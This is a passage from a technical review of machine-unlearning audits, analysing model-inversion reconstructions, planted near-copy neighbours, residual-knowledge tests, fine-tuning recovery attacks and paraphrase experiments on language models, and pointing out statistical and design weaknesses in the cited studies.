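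The prior loss rewards candidates that the network classifies confidently and, despite its name, uses no prior knowledge about the data. Model inversion also rewards confidence, so the prior loss may likewise push candidates towards a typical member of the class. The limit on pixel changes keeps this effect small only if ε is small.

The auditor compares the target with every recovered candidate. The result is True if at least one candidate has an SSIM with the target far above a threshold η, for which Xu and colleagues give no value. If the result is True before unlearning and False afterwards, the auditor concludes that the company carried out the unlearning. If it is True both times, the auditor concludes that the company did not. If the search can't find the target in the original model, the auditor draws no conclusion.

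In tests with retraining, SSIM fell sharply for removed images but stayed high for retained ones. The search still worked after Xu and colleagues deleted a random 20% of the weights in each layer, a change that caused a check based on planted triggers to fail.

Their result for relabelling was less expected. They recovered more images resembling the training data after relabelling than before, and concluded that relabelling deepens the influence it is supposed to remove. It might instead have made the images easier to find, because wrong labels make images harder for a network to fit, and Buzaglo and colleagues had found that the hardest images are the easiest to reconstruct.

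UnlearnGuard's theoretical argument is that, after successful unlearning, the stationarity equation sums over only the retain set. The target's gradient is no longer in the sum, so the search should no longer find the target. But if the retain set contains close copies of the target, their gradients remain in the sum and may be almost the same as the target's. The result can then be True both before and after an honest retraining. In 2024, Xu and colleagues would have taken this as proof that the company had not unlearned the sample, falsely accusing it. In the similarity-entailed test, they know they retrained the model, so they interpret the same result as influence that survived retraining.

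### Other training sets that fit the same weights

Haim and colleagues could not fully explain why their search found real training images, since nothing guaranteed that the equation had only one solution. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that without prior knowledge of the data, the equation can have infinitely many solutions. They call a collection of images a KKT set if some choice of non-negative multipliers brings the stationarity gap to zero. The real training set is one KKT set, and they give two ways of making others from it.

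Both depend on the activation pattern, which is the set of ReLU units switched on for a given image. Among images with the same pattern, the gradient is an affine function of the image, ∇θΦ(θ; x) = Ax + c, where A and c are fixed.

The merge lemma concerns two images, x₁ and x₂, with the same label, the same activation pattern and positive multipliers. One can replace them with a single weighted average,

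x̄ = (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂),

and give it the multiplier λ₁ + λ₂. The total stays the same because

λ₁(Ax₁ + c) + λ₂(Ax₂ + c) = (λ₁ + λ₂)(Ax̄ + c).

The split lemma does the reverse, replacing one image with two. An image x with multiplier λ can be replaced with x + aν and x − bν, where ν is any direction of change in the pixels, if both new images keep the activation pattern and predicted class of x. Their multipliers are λb/(a + b) and λa/(a + b), respectively. For example, an image with a multiplier of 2 and a pixel of brightness 0.5 can become two images with multipliers of 1, one with that pixel at brightness 0.3 and the other with it at 0.7.

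For two-layer networks, repeated splitting can produce KKT sets arbitrarily far from the real data if the training images have no component in some direction. In MNIST, for example, many pixels near the edge are black in every image. At an exact KKT point, the first-layer weights attached to such a pixel are zero, so its brightness doesn't affect the output. Splitting an image can therefore give one new image a very large positive value at that pixel and the other a very large negative value. Knowing the permitted range of pixel values rules out the most extreme of these alternatives.

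Refael and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters. They trained a network on 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1, then started the search from spheres of various sizes. Every run ended with a loss between 330 and 332, but the recovered points were further from the real ones when the starting radius was further from 1. They also trained networks on CIFAR images after adding a constant to every pixel, and ran the search without knowledge of the shift. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 the search failed. The reconstructions often looked like averages of several training images, as the merge lemma would predict.

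These results don't contradict the successful 2022 reconstructions, because Haim and colleagues used the pixel range both in the loss and to choose their starting noise. UnlearnGuard replaced the pixel-range term with the confidence term, so choosing the starting noise well matters more. A good fit to the weights is not enough to show that a recovered picture is a real training image.

The ambiguity does not affect every kind of model. In *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*, Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025) studied kernel models, which make predictions by comparing a new input with each training sample. They proved that, for many common kernels, a search that exactly matches the model's outputs on enough random inputs must return every training sample. Any other samples it returns have no effect on the model. With a Gaussian kernel, for example,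 each training sample contributes a bell-shaped bump, and two neighbouring bumps never add up to a single bump of the same width between them. A perfect search on a kernel model trained on the five altered portraits would therefore recover those five pictures and not the deleted original.

### How near-copies can average into the target

A ReLU network has no such guarantee. Refael and colleagues do not discuss unlearning, but their merge lemma suggests how a deleted image could be recovered from a network that never trained on it. Altered copies of one picture have the same label, and some may also have the same activation pattern. If those copies lie on the margin, one can merge them repeatedly until a single weighted average replaces them all, and the stationarity equation still holds. The average also stays within the permitted pixel range, so knowing that range does not rule it out.

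The average may resemble the target more than any single copy does. For example, suppose the target has four pixels with brightness 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, and the retain set contains four copies, each with a different pixel blacked out. These copies are small versions of the masked images that Xu and colleagues used as neighbours. Suppose also that the copies have equal multipliers and the same activation pattern. The SSIM values below treat the four pixels as one window and omit the small constants.

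| Image | Pixels | SSIM with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target (deleted) | 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 | 1 |
| Copy without pixel 1 | 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 | 0 |
| Copy without pixel 2 | 0.8, 0, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.79 |
| Copy without pixel 3 | 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0 |
| Copy without pixel 4 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0 | 0.79 |
| Average of the four copies | 0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.92 |

Each pixel is intact in three of the four copies, so averaging the copies gives the whole target at three-quarters brightness. An auditor who recovered this image might well conclude that the network had retained the original, even though the image came entirely from damaged copies.

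The result depends on the multipliers. If the copy without pixel 1 has a multiplier of 5 and the others have multipliers of 1, the average becomes (0.3, 0.35, 0.7, 0.35). Its SSIM with the target falls to 0.43, and two of the individual copies would match the target better. Averaging also removes only damage that differs between copies, so a pixel blacked out in every copy would stay black in the average.

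In a real network, a blacked-out patch may switch some units on or off, and the lemma then doesn't allow an exact merge. Copies that are not on the margin contribute nothing. Even where a merge is possible, the lemma shows only that the average fits the weights as well as the separate copies do, not that a search will find it. Refael and colleagues saw such averages in their experiments with shifted images, which makes it plausible that a search would find one, but their searches used less prior knowledge than an auditor of ordinary photographs would have.

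Averaging can also happen after the search. For each training image, Haim and colleagues and Buzaglo and colleagues averaged the closest candidate with all those nearly as close, instead of scoring the closest one alone, and this improved the picture. If a search recovered several damaged copies separately, this step could combine them into something closer to the deleted target. Xu and colleagues describe choosing a single recovered image for the similarity-entailed test, so any averaging would have to happen during the search.

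They could check for merging by comparing the chosen image with each neighbour and with averages of the neighbours. A recovered image that resembled an average more than any single neighbour would suggest merging. One that reproduced a particular neighbour's blacked-out patches would suggest the search had found that neighbour.

### What a high SSIM can show

In the similarity-entailed test, Xu and colleagues run the search on the model before and after unlearning, each time keeping the recovered image most similar to the target. They then measure each chosen image's SSIM with the target and compare the two scores. The auditor needs the target to choose both images.

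Choosing the best of many candidates raises the score. Suppose a candidate unrelated to the target has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding some SSIM threshold. If there are 1,000 independent candidates, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With the 100,000 candidates that Haim and colleagues generated for each network, it would be almost certain. Real candidates are not independent, and the true chance depends on the images and the threshold. Still, a score means little unless the reader knows how many candidates the auditor searched. Accidental matches are more likely for simple pictures such as handwritten digits, because one person's 3 can look much like another's.

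A useful baseline would be the best score for comparable images when neither the images nor planted copies of them were in the training data. Xu and colleagues' runs without neighbours come close to this. In those runs, the SSIM fell sharply after they retrained without the target. They chose the best match in those runs too, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the high scores when neighbours were present.

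An SSIM well above such a baseline after retraining therefore shows that the weights contain enough information to produce a picture close to the target. The picture may still come from one neighbour or a blend of several. A high SSIM also doesn't show that a stranger could obtain the target, because without the original they would have to pick it out from thousands of candidates, many of them noise. They could discard candidates with very small multipliers, as Haim and colleagues did in their trial with points on a circle, and look for anything resembling a face. But without the woman's portrait, they couldn't be sure whether a face they found was hers or a mixture of several people's.

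## Image experiments with planted neighbours

Xu and colleagues built three image collections for the test, one each from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, in the same format as MNIST) and CIFAR-10 (colour pictures). Each collection has 500 images, 50 from each of ten classes. Three of the images are targets, each with five neighbours, and the other 482 come unaltered from the original dataset.

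### Making the neighbours

Xu and colleagues made each neighbour by dividing the target into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and turning a fixed share of them black, with the blocks chosen at random separately for each copy. The share was 30% for MNIST, 10% for Fashion-MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10. An MNIST image is 28 pixels square, so it has 14 × 14 = 196 blocks, and each copy loses about 59 of them.

Each copy loses 59 of the 196 blocks, but the five copies lose different ones. The chance that all five lose a particular block is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Over 196 blocks, an average of 0.48 blocks are missing from every copy, and roughly three targets in five have no such block. In those cases, anyone holding the five copies could restore the target exactly by taking the brightest value at each pixel, because the masking only darkens pixels. Even a block missing from every copy often makes no difference,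 since most of a digit image is already black.

The retain set therefore contains almost the whole target. A retrained model can't reveal more about the target than the retain set does, but here that limit still allows it to reveal almost all of the target.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the copies as quite different from their targets. They measured this with cosine similarity, which treats each image as a list of pixel values and compares the directions of the two lists. It equals 1 if the images are the same apart from overall brightness. In a masked copy, each pixel either keeps the target's value or becomes zero, so the formula reduces to

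cosine(target, copy) = √(S_kept / S_all),

where S_all is the sum of the target's squared pixel values and S_kept is the same sum over the surviving pixels only. At a masking rate r, the surviving pixels hold on average a share 1 − r of the total, so the cosine should be about √(1 − r). For two copies of the same target, only pixels that survive in both contribute to the numerator, and the expected value is about 1 − r. The same reasoning gives (1 − r) / √((1 − r)² + r(1 − r)/5) for the target and the average of its five copies.

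| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking rate | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Blocks in an image | 196 | 196 | 256 |
| Blocks masked per copy | 59 | 20 | 13 |
| Average number of blocks missing from all five copies | 0.48 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| Cosine, target and one copy | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Cosine, two copies | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cosine, target and average of five copies | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

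Xu and colleagues report that the similarity between most MNIST samples is below 0.8, which they take as a sign of substantial differences. The calculation gives a typical copy a similarity of 0.84 to its target. A digit covers only a few dozen blocks, so individual copies will vary by about 0.04 in either direction by chance, and some will fall below 0.8. The comparison may also include the similarity between one copy and another. A target and its five copies form fifteen pairs, and ten of these consist of two copies, with an expected cosine of 0.70. If these pairs are included, most of the values would be below 0.8 even though most copies have a similarity above 0.8 to the target.

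They also describe the pixel-level differences in the other two collections as significant, but cosines of 0.95 and 0.97 on raw pixel values don't support that description. Subtracting the average brightness first would lower the cosines, but the CIFAR-10 copies would still match their targets exactly in 95% of their area.

Xu and colleagues also checked that the copies resemble their targets in content. They passed all the images through ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, and reduced its internal features to a two-dimensional map. Each target was grouped with its copies on the map. From this they infer that the copies will affect a model in much the same way as the target. That is plausible, but closeness in one network's features does not measure how an image affects another network's training.

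For another version of the MNIST collection, they made the neighbours by adding random noise to the target. The results agreed with those from masking, and they conclude that how the neighbours are made doesn't matter much. But the two methods are similar. Both start from perfectly aligned copies of the target and damage each copy independently, so averaging the copies largely cancels out the damage. Averaging five noisy copies, for example, cuts the variance of the noise to a fifth. A second photograph of the same person from a slightly different angle would be a harder case, because averaging misaligned pictures blurs them.

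### Recovering neighbours and targets

Xu and colleagues first tested whether unlearning a target also removes its neighbours. In each collection they chose one neighbour of each target and one unrelated retained image for comparison. They searched the original model for these images, retrained without the targets, and searched again. The SSIM scores hardly changed for either the neighbours or the unrelated image.

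That result was almost certain, so the experiment is more useful as a check on the search. The search still recovers retained images after retraining, so if it can no longer find a target, the reason is probably not that the search fails in general.

Xu and colleagues then searched for the targets themselves, with and without neighbours in the training data. Before unlearning, they could recover close matches in both cases. After retraining, they could recover close matches only with neighbours present, although they could still recover an unrelated retained image without neighbours. They found this pattern in all three collections and in the noisy version of MNIST. They plot the scores in charts but state no values, and the text describes the scores only as high, significantly lower or still highly similar.

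This comparison is the strongest part of the design because the two conditions differ in whether the copies are present. It is good evidence that near-copies in a retain set can expose a deleted image. When Xu and colleagues later removed the copies along with the target, recovery failed again.

Xu and colleagues also tested relabelling, an approximate unlearning method that could have left some of the target's own influence behind, but they report results only for MNIST. They write that the target's influence remained, but the captions describe recovered images next to the neighbours, as in the first experiment, and there is no relabelling run without neighbours. A high score for the target would be evidence that its influence remained only if it exceeded the retrained model's score on the same data.

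The experiments are also small. They use three targets in each of three collections, plus those in the noisy version, and Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs. Training and the search both start from random values, so another run would give somewhat different scores. The direction of the effect is consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but its size is less certain, especially since the three targets in a collection share a training set and aren't independent. Using collections of 500 images also makes the search easier, since it recovers fewer images from larger training sets.

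### Which picture did the search find?

The images recovered after retraining might be single neighbours or blends of several, which the merge lemma allows. Xu and colleagues don't report the SSIM between the neighbours and the target, or whether the recovered images are closer to a neighbour than to the target.

We can roughly estimate the SSIM between an image and its masked copy by treating the whole image as a single window. If the image has mean brightness μ and variance σ², on a scale from 0 to 1, masking at rate r gives a copy with mean (1 − r)μ and variance (1 − r)σ² + r(1 − r)μ², and its covariance with the original is (1 − r)σ². The estimated SSIM is about 0.76 for MNIST, with typical values of μ = 0.13 and σ = 0.31, and about 0.90 for CIFAR-10, with μ = 0.47 and σ = 0.25. Real SSIM uses small windows, which could change these figures considerably, because empty corners of a digit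 image score 1 while a black block in a smooth sky scores badly.

Even so, a neighbour could probably pass as a good reconstruction of the target, since Buzaglo and colleagues accepted any score above 0.4. If the search perfectly reconstructed one neighbour and nothing else, the test would record a successful recovery of the target.

The expected cosines for MNIST, again for raw pixels at a 30% masking rate, show how to tell a recovered copy from a blend.

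| If the recovered image is | Cosine with the target | Cosine with the closest copy | Cosine with the other copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the copies | 0.84 | 1 | 0.70 |
| The average of the five copies | 0.96 | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |
| The target | 1 | about 0.84 | about 0.84 |

Recovered images are grainy, so all these values would be lower in practice. A recovered copy should still match one neighbour much better than it matches the target, and a blend should still match the target better than it matches any neighbour.

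If the search can only return individual neighbours, a stranger learns nothing beyond what somebody's retained picture already shows. But a search that blends neighbours could expose a deleted picture more clearly than any single retained picture does, so deleting the closest copy might not be enough to protect the person who asked for deletion.

Heavier masking would separate the two possibilities further. At a masking rate of 70%, the expected cosine with the target is 0.55 for one copy and 0.83 for the average of five copies. Xu and colleagues used a single masking rate for each collection, lowest for the photographs and highest for the digits, so any difference between the collections could come from the masking rate or from the kind of image. The results therefore can't show how similar a neighbour has to be. Running several rates on one collection, and scoring each recovered image against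 every copy, would answer both questions with the existing method.

### Residual knowledge near a forgotten image

Other researchers have designed tests for what an unlearning algorithm itself leaves behind. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, add small amounts of noise to a forgotten image and check whether the unlearned model recognises it more often than a retrained model does. For a forgotten image x with the correct class y, they define its residual knowledge as

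r(x, y) = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y],

where m is the unlearned model, a is the retrained model, and x′ is a randomly perturbed version of x. They estimate it by showing both models the same 100 perturbed versions. If the unlearned model classifies 90 of them correctly and the retrained model 75, the residual knowledge is 1.2. A value above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still knows something about the image that it couldn't have learned from the retained data.

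Unlike Xu and colleagues' neighbours, the perturbed images are used only in testing, not in training. They are also much closer to the original. Hsu and colleagues use noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or 8 levels out of 255. Blacking out 5% of a CIFAR-10 image whose typical brightness is 0.5 changes it by about √0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11 on the same measure, nearly four times as much.

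In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Hsu and colleagues tested ways to make a network forget half of its training pictures of aeroplanes. The original model classified all of these pictures correctly, while the retrained model misclassified about 9.5% of them. One unlearning method, which continues training the original model on the retain set, left residual knowledge about as high as in the original model. Gradient ascent lowered it too far, to below 1 even without noise.

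Hsu and colleagues' most quoted result concerns noisy gradient descent, which also continues training on the retain set but adds random noise to each update. About 7% of the forgotten images had residual knowledge above 1 at noise levels near 0.03, and the share peaked at 9.3% at 0.019. They present this result as evidence of a widespread privacy risk.

Hsu and colleagues don't provide the comparison needed to interpret the figure. They leave the retrained model out of their charts because its residual knowledge is 1 by definition, but this is only true when it is compared with itself. Two models retrained from different starting weights also disagree about some noisy images. If two equally good retrained models differed on 20% of the images, each would do better on about half of those, so about 10% would have a value above 1 even though neither model contained any trace of the forgotten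 images. Hsu and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds, so they could have compared one retrained model with another.

Other results from the same experiment make the 7% look less alarming. At the highest noise level, the model unlearned by noisy gradient descent classified only 9% of the perturbed images correctly, compared with 73% for the retrained model, so the 7% are exceptions to its generally much worse performance.

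The ratio is also undefined if the retrained model never gives the correct class, because the denominator is then zero. Hsu and colleagues report that, with no noise, none of the forgotten images had a value above 1. Yet their accuracy and disagreement figures imply that the unlearned model correctly classified at least 4.8% of the forgotten images that the retrained model got wrong. The calculation seems to have left these images out, although they are the clearest examples of what it was designed to find.

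The results for the forget set as a whole are more convincing. The original model, which had trained on the forgotten pictures, classified 83% of them correctly at the highest noise level, 10 percentage points more than the retrained model. So training on a picture makes a model better at recognising noisy versions of it, and an unlearning method that leaves this advantage in place has not fully removed the picture's influence.

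Hsu and colleagues also argue that some disagreement near a forgotten image is inevitable, even for a method that satisfies the formal definition of unlearning. They use a fact about geometry in many dimensions. Scale every image so that it becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1, and suppose that two models disagree on half of the sphere. The share of the sphere that is further than τ from any point of disagreement is at most

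√(π/8) × exp(−(d − 1)τ²/2),

where d is the number of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so with τ = 0.1 this share is less than one in a million. Almost every image would then be close to one on which the models disagree.

The geometry is sound, but it starts from a strong assumption of disagreement on half the sphere. The proof also takes an upper limit on how often the unlearned and retrained models can have very different probabilities, and wrongly uses it as the probability that they do. Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition for any positive ε and δ, so the argument would imply large differences between two identical distributions. It is therefore better to measure residual knowledge than to assume it must occur.

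To reduce it, Hsu and colleagues fine-tune the model to keep its accuracy on the retain set while raising its error on perturbed forget images. On CIFAR-10 this raised the error too far by the standard of retraining. At the highest noise level, their model misclassified 62% of the perturbed images, compared with 27% for the retrained model. They consider values below 1 tolerable because a model that can't recognise the forgotten images poses less of a privacy risk.

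Planted neighbours would make this test less sensitive, whereas in Xu and colleagues' test they produce the positive result. A retrained model that has trained on five close copies of the target will classify nearly every noisy version of the target correctly. Suppose it gets 99 out of 100 right. The unlearned model can't get more than 100, so its residual knowledge can't exceed about 1.01, however much of the target remains in its weights.

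### Fine-tuning the unlearned model

Some traces of unlearned data may show in a model's answers only after further training. In *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the unlearned model and look for data that it relearns unusually easily. They reason that approximate unlearning often changes the originally trained weights only slightly. The model may then give the same answers as a model retrained without the forgotten data, but relearn that data after a little training.

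For individual images, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on retained images, at about a tenth of the original learning rate. If the weights are still near their old position, this tends to pull them back.
2. The attacker then runs a membership inference attack. The forgotten images should by now stand out from images that were never used.

An attacker without the retain set can instead use the 20,000 images that an initial membership attack ranks as most likely to be training data. Some of these guesses will be wrong. If fine-tuning on the guesses created a false signal, the attack would also appear to succeed against the retrained models, so those models serve as a check.

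To test whether a model has forgotten a class, Xiao and colleagues fine-tune it on examples of that class and count the steps until it classifies 75% of them correctly. The score is 1 minus the fraction of the 75-step maximum used, so a class that takes 15 steps scores 0.8. They compare this score with those of classes the model never trained on, and average scores over four learning rates because the best rate varies between unlearning methods.

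The table gives the attack's accuracy in percent, where random guessing would score 50. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its hundred classes merged into twenty. Influence unlearning estimates how the forget samples affected the weights and tries to cancel that effect.

| Unlearning method | Single images, CIFAR-10 | Single images, CIFAR-20 | Whole class, CIFAR-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 50.3 | 51.4 | 50.0 |
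| Random relabelling | 52.2 | 57.1 | 95.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.6 | 72.9 | 71.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 58.4 | 72.7 | 89.0 |

The attack does no better than guessing on retrained models, so what it detects in the other models comes from the unlearning method, not from the retained images. Xu and colleagues' relabelling experiment lacks this comparison with retrained models. Relabelling leaves little trace of single images here, but a very strong trace of a whole class. Xiao and colleagues suggest that relabelling mainly changes the layers near the output, so the earlier layers still group the forgotten class together.

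In some cases, the fine-tuning makes ordinary membership inference considerably more accurate. After gradient ascent on CIFAR-20, the same membership attack was 72.9% accurate with fine-tuning and 61.8% without it. When 10% of the unused images were wrongly flagged, the full attack identified 44% of the forgotten ones, compared with only about 11% for a retrained model. During the attack, the unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten images rose by nearly 15 percentage points. Across the unlearning methods, the size of this rise had a correlation of 0.87 with the attack's success.

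Xiao and colleagues also designed an unlearning method to resist the attack. It changes the model's internal features for the forget samples to make them as unrelated as possible to the original ones, then trains on the retain set until the model converges. The method reduced the attack's accuracy on single images to 50.5% for CIFAR-10 and 53.8% for CIFAR-20, and took less than a tenth of the time of retraining.

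In a further experiment, they taught Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to draw particular people, and then had it unlearn one of them. The attacker fine-tuned the model, under a new name, on four public photographs of the forgotten person, none of them from the training data. After SalUn, an existing unlearning method that changes only the weights most relevant to the forgotten data, the model produced a recognisable likeness in about 20 steps. A retrained model needed about 65. Four photographs are enough to teach the model a new face, so the attacker got a portrait in both cases. The evidence that SalUn's unlearning was incomplete is that the attacker needed about 45 fewer steps than with the retrained model.

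The attack's clean result for retraining depends on how Xiao and colleagues chose the forget set. In the single-image experiments, they picked 10% of the training images at random and planted no copies. In a similarity-entailed dataset, a retrained model would have trained on five near-copies of each target, and fine-tuning on the retain set would train it on them again. The model would probably become as confident about the target as about its real training images, and the attack would then classify the target as part of the training data. Only a comparison with a model retrained on the same neighbours could correct for this.

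## Language-model experiments with paraphrased neighbours

For language models, Xu and colleagues added paraphrases of the target to the training data instead of damaged copies. A masked photograph keeps most of the original's pixels, but a paraphrase can express the same answer in almost entirely different words. So a model trained on fifty paraphrases may learn all the information in a deleted answer without being able to reproduce it word for word.

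### The Similarity-Entailed PKU dataset

The dataset, Similarity-Entailed PKU, starts from 50 target question-and-answer pairs in PKU-Alignment. Xu and colleagues chose this collection partly because they thought openly available models were unlikely to know its contents already. Because some pairs concern crimes, the researchers used llama2-uncensored, a variant of Meta's Llama 2 that rarely refuses requests, to write the paraphrases. They submitted each target 100 times with an instruction to rephrase it and return nothing else.

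Even this model sometimes asked for a less offensive question. Xu and colleagues discarded those replies, along with any that offered several alternative wordings, and cut introductory remarks from the rest. They kept 50 paraphrases of each of the 50 targets and added 2,450 other pairs from PKU-Alignment. The final dataset of 5,000 pairs is 1% targets, 50% paraphrases and 49% other pairs. Some of the other pairs may also resemble a target, since the original collection contains many similar entries.

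A clustering program grouped the paraphrases by topic, which suggests that they kept their meaning. Xu and colleagues use length as evidence that the wording varies. In one topic, the answers average 601 characters with a variance of 15,196, which they take as a sign of highly diverse expression. But variance is in squared characters, and the standard deviation is about 123 characters, or a fifth of the average. The proportion is about the same for the questions. Length is also a poor measure of wording, since two answers of equal length may have no words in common. The ROUGE score between each paraphrase and its target would have been more useful, because a model could get that score by reciting the paraphrase.

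### Methods, models and baselines

A target's score, KM, is the ROUGE overlap between the model's reply and the deleted answer, although the definition leaves open which version of ROUGE to use. For the neighbours of a target x, written S(x), the score of a model M is an average over the 50 paraphrases, each with its own question q′ and answer a′, where M(q′) is the model's reply:

KM(M, S(x)) = (1/50) × Σ ROUGE(M(q′), a′).

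Xu and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods. Two, random-answer fine-tuning and task vectors, had no objective to protect the retain set. The other six combined random-answer fine-tuning, gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation with one of two such objectives. One objective continues ordinary training on the retain set. The other penalises the model if its word probabilities on the retain set differ from those of the original model.

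Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 (1 billion and 3 billion weights), GPT-Neo (1.3 billion and 2.7 billion) and OPT (1.3 billion) on the dataset. They then unlearned a target and compared the resulting scores with two baselines. The pre-fine-tuning baseline is the score of the public model, and the pre-unlearning baseline is the score of the fine-tuned model.

| Training data | Questions asked after unlearning | Models | Scores after unlearning |
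|---|---|---|---|
| Targets and paraphrases | Those in the paraphrases | Llama 1B and 3B, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B | Between the baselines, except for one method on Llama 1B |
| Targets, with or without paraphrases | Those in the targets | Llama 1B and 3B, GPT-Neo 2.7B, OPT 1.3B | Usually higher with paraphrases, with exceptions on OPT |
| Targets without paraphrases | Those in the paraphrases | Llama 1B and 3B, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B | Between the baselines |

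### Paraphrases in the training data

Unlearning one pair did affect its neighbours, since their scores fell below the pre-unlearning baseline. Xu and colleagues conclude that the impact on paraphrases is minimal because the scores stayed above the pre-fine-tuning baseline, but a score between the two baselines doesn't show how large the impact was. If the public model scores 0.20 and the fine-tuned model 0.70, a score of 0.65 would mean that the model had lost one-tenth of what it gained from fine-tuning, while a score of 0.25 would mean that it had lost nine-tenths.

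The exception was one method applied to the 1B Llama model, which then answered the paraphrased questions worse than the public model did. Xu and colleagues call this over-unlearning, since the model had lost its basic ability to answer such questions. A low score on the target would not show that unlearning had succeeded here, because a model that produces gibberish scores low on everything.

Training on paraphrases raised the 3B Llama model's scores on the targets' own questions in almost every comparison. Task vectors already removed too little, and the paraphrases made this shortfall worse.

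The two conditions differ in training as well as in what remains after unlearning. With paraphrases, each pass through the training data includes a target's content 51 times instead of once, so the model may learn it more firmly. The unlearning request then covers only one of the 51 versions. Xu and colleagues tested only 50 paraphrases per target, so the results can't show whether five would have a similar effect. A dataset in which half the pairs restate 50 targets is also an extreme case, although web text contains near-duplicates too.

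On OPT, the results for at least two methods contradicted the conclusion. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the unlearning methods being only weakly effective. They may be right, since a method that removes almost nothing leaves a high score whether or not there are paraphrases. But weak unlearning could just as well explain some of the high scores on other models that they attribute to the paraphrases.

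### Paraphrases held out as test questions

In the held-out experiment, Xu and colleagues left the paraphrases out of training and used them only as test questions. The scores again fell between the baselines, and Xu and colleagues conclude that unlearning a target is unlikely to affect similar test questions. They suggest that these questions were unaffected because unlearning had failed to remove similar samples from the training data. That can't be the reason, since the training data in this experiment contained no paraphrases.

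Two other explanations fit better. Unlearning may have removed the target incompletely, and what remained helped the model answer a reworded question. Or the model may have learned a style of answering from the rest of the fine-tuning data. The Llama models in the experiment had been trained to refuse many harmful requests, and a refusal shares few words with a detailed answer. Fine-tuning on compliant answers would raise ROUGE on other questions of the same kind, even those whose answers the model had never seen. The pre-fine-tuning baseline is therefore too low to represent a model that has forgotten one pair.

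### The missing retrained model

Xu and colleagues didn't retrain any language models, on the grounds that retraining from scratch is expensive. That is true of a whole language model, but the reference needed here requires only one more fine-tuning run per model, starting from the same public model and using the same data without the 50 targets. They had already fine-tuned their models with and without paraphrases. The extra run would have given a reference for every unlearning method.

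As in the relabelling experiment on images, a high score means little without a reference model, here one fine-tuned on the paraphrases alone. Suppose the unlearned model scores 0.55 on the target's question. If the reference model also scores 0.55, the paraphrases explain the whole result. If the reference model scores 0.40, the unlearning was probably incomplete. If it scores 0.65, the unlearning damaged what the model had learned from the retained pairs.

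The retain-set objectives also complicate the result, because Xu and colleagues apply them to the remaining data, which by their definitions include the target's paraphrases. Six of the eight methods therefore trained the model to preserve its answers to the paraphrased questions, which the researchers then counted as a failure to forget. These objectives can't be the whole explanation, because the paraphrases also kept scores above the pre-fine-tuning baseline under the two methods without them. In a later experiment, Xu and colleagues got lower scores by adding noise and fresh paraphrases to the unlearning step.

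### Forgetting that spreads to other people's data

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, found that unlearning some people's private details left a model almost as unable to produce the details of people not named in the request as of those who were. They fine-tuned the 3B version of Llama 3.2 on news articles and on details such as email addresses from the Enron emails, a public archive of about 500,000 messages from the energy company. Every question about a detail used the same template, which asked for a given type of information about a given person.

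They split the private details into a known set, which they gave to the unlearning method, and an unknown set, which they withheld. The retain set contained only news. They then asked the unlearned model for the details directly, and again after an attacker had fine-tuned it on 50 examples. The table shows how often the model produced the correct detail when the known set was 20% of the total.

| Model or method | Direct question: known / unknown | After the attacker's fine-tuning: known / unknown |
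|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.53% overall | 60.60% overall |
| Retrained on news only | 0.02% overall | 13.14% overall |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 0.24% / 0.43% | 53.10% / 53.30% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.49% / 0.49% | 56.83% / 58.22% |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for drift on the retain set | 12.20% / 13.13% | 66.10% / 64.58% |
| Shuffled answers, with training on the retain set | 40.73% / 38.87% | 65.12% / 63.08% |

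Direct questions give better evidence that forgetting had spread than the results after an attack. Gradient ascent with training on the retain set reduced correct answers about the unknown set from roughly 14.5% to 0.43%, a drop of 97%. With a known set of only 5%, direct retrieval still fell below 1% for both sets. Chen and colleagues cite the nearly equal 53.10% and 53.30% as a sign of spread, but these figures measure how much an attack recovered, and they are only about seven percentage points below the original model's 60.60%.

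The retrained model's 13.14% suggests that much of the information remained in the model after unlearning, though the comparison isn't quite fair. The attacker made ten passes through the 50 examples on the model unlearned by gradient ascent with retain-set training, but only three on the original and retrained models.

The result was very different on GPT-2 Large, an older model, where the attacker made ten passes in every case. The attack extracted 42.07% of the details from a retrained model that had never trained on them, compared with 46.72% from the original. Putting a few examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, extracted 35.17%. This is probably because company email addresses tend to follow a pattern, so anyone who has seen a few can work out others from people's names. As in the similarity-entailed test, the information can be recovered without counterfactual influence,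 but here the clues come from other people's addresses.

Recovery rates sometimes differed between the known and unknown sets. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 424 questions from the TOFU benchmark about the birth dates and birthplaces of invented authors. After gradient ascent, the model answered none of the direct questions correctly. After the attack, it recovered 26.19% of the known details but only 8.82% of the unknown ones.

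### How unlearning one sample changes another

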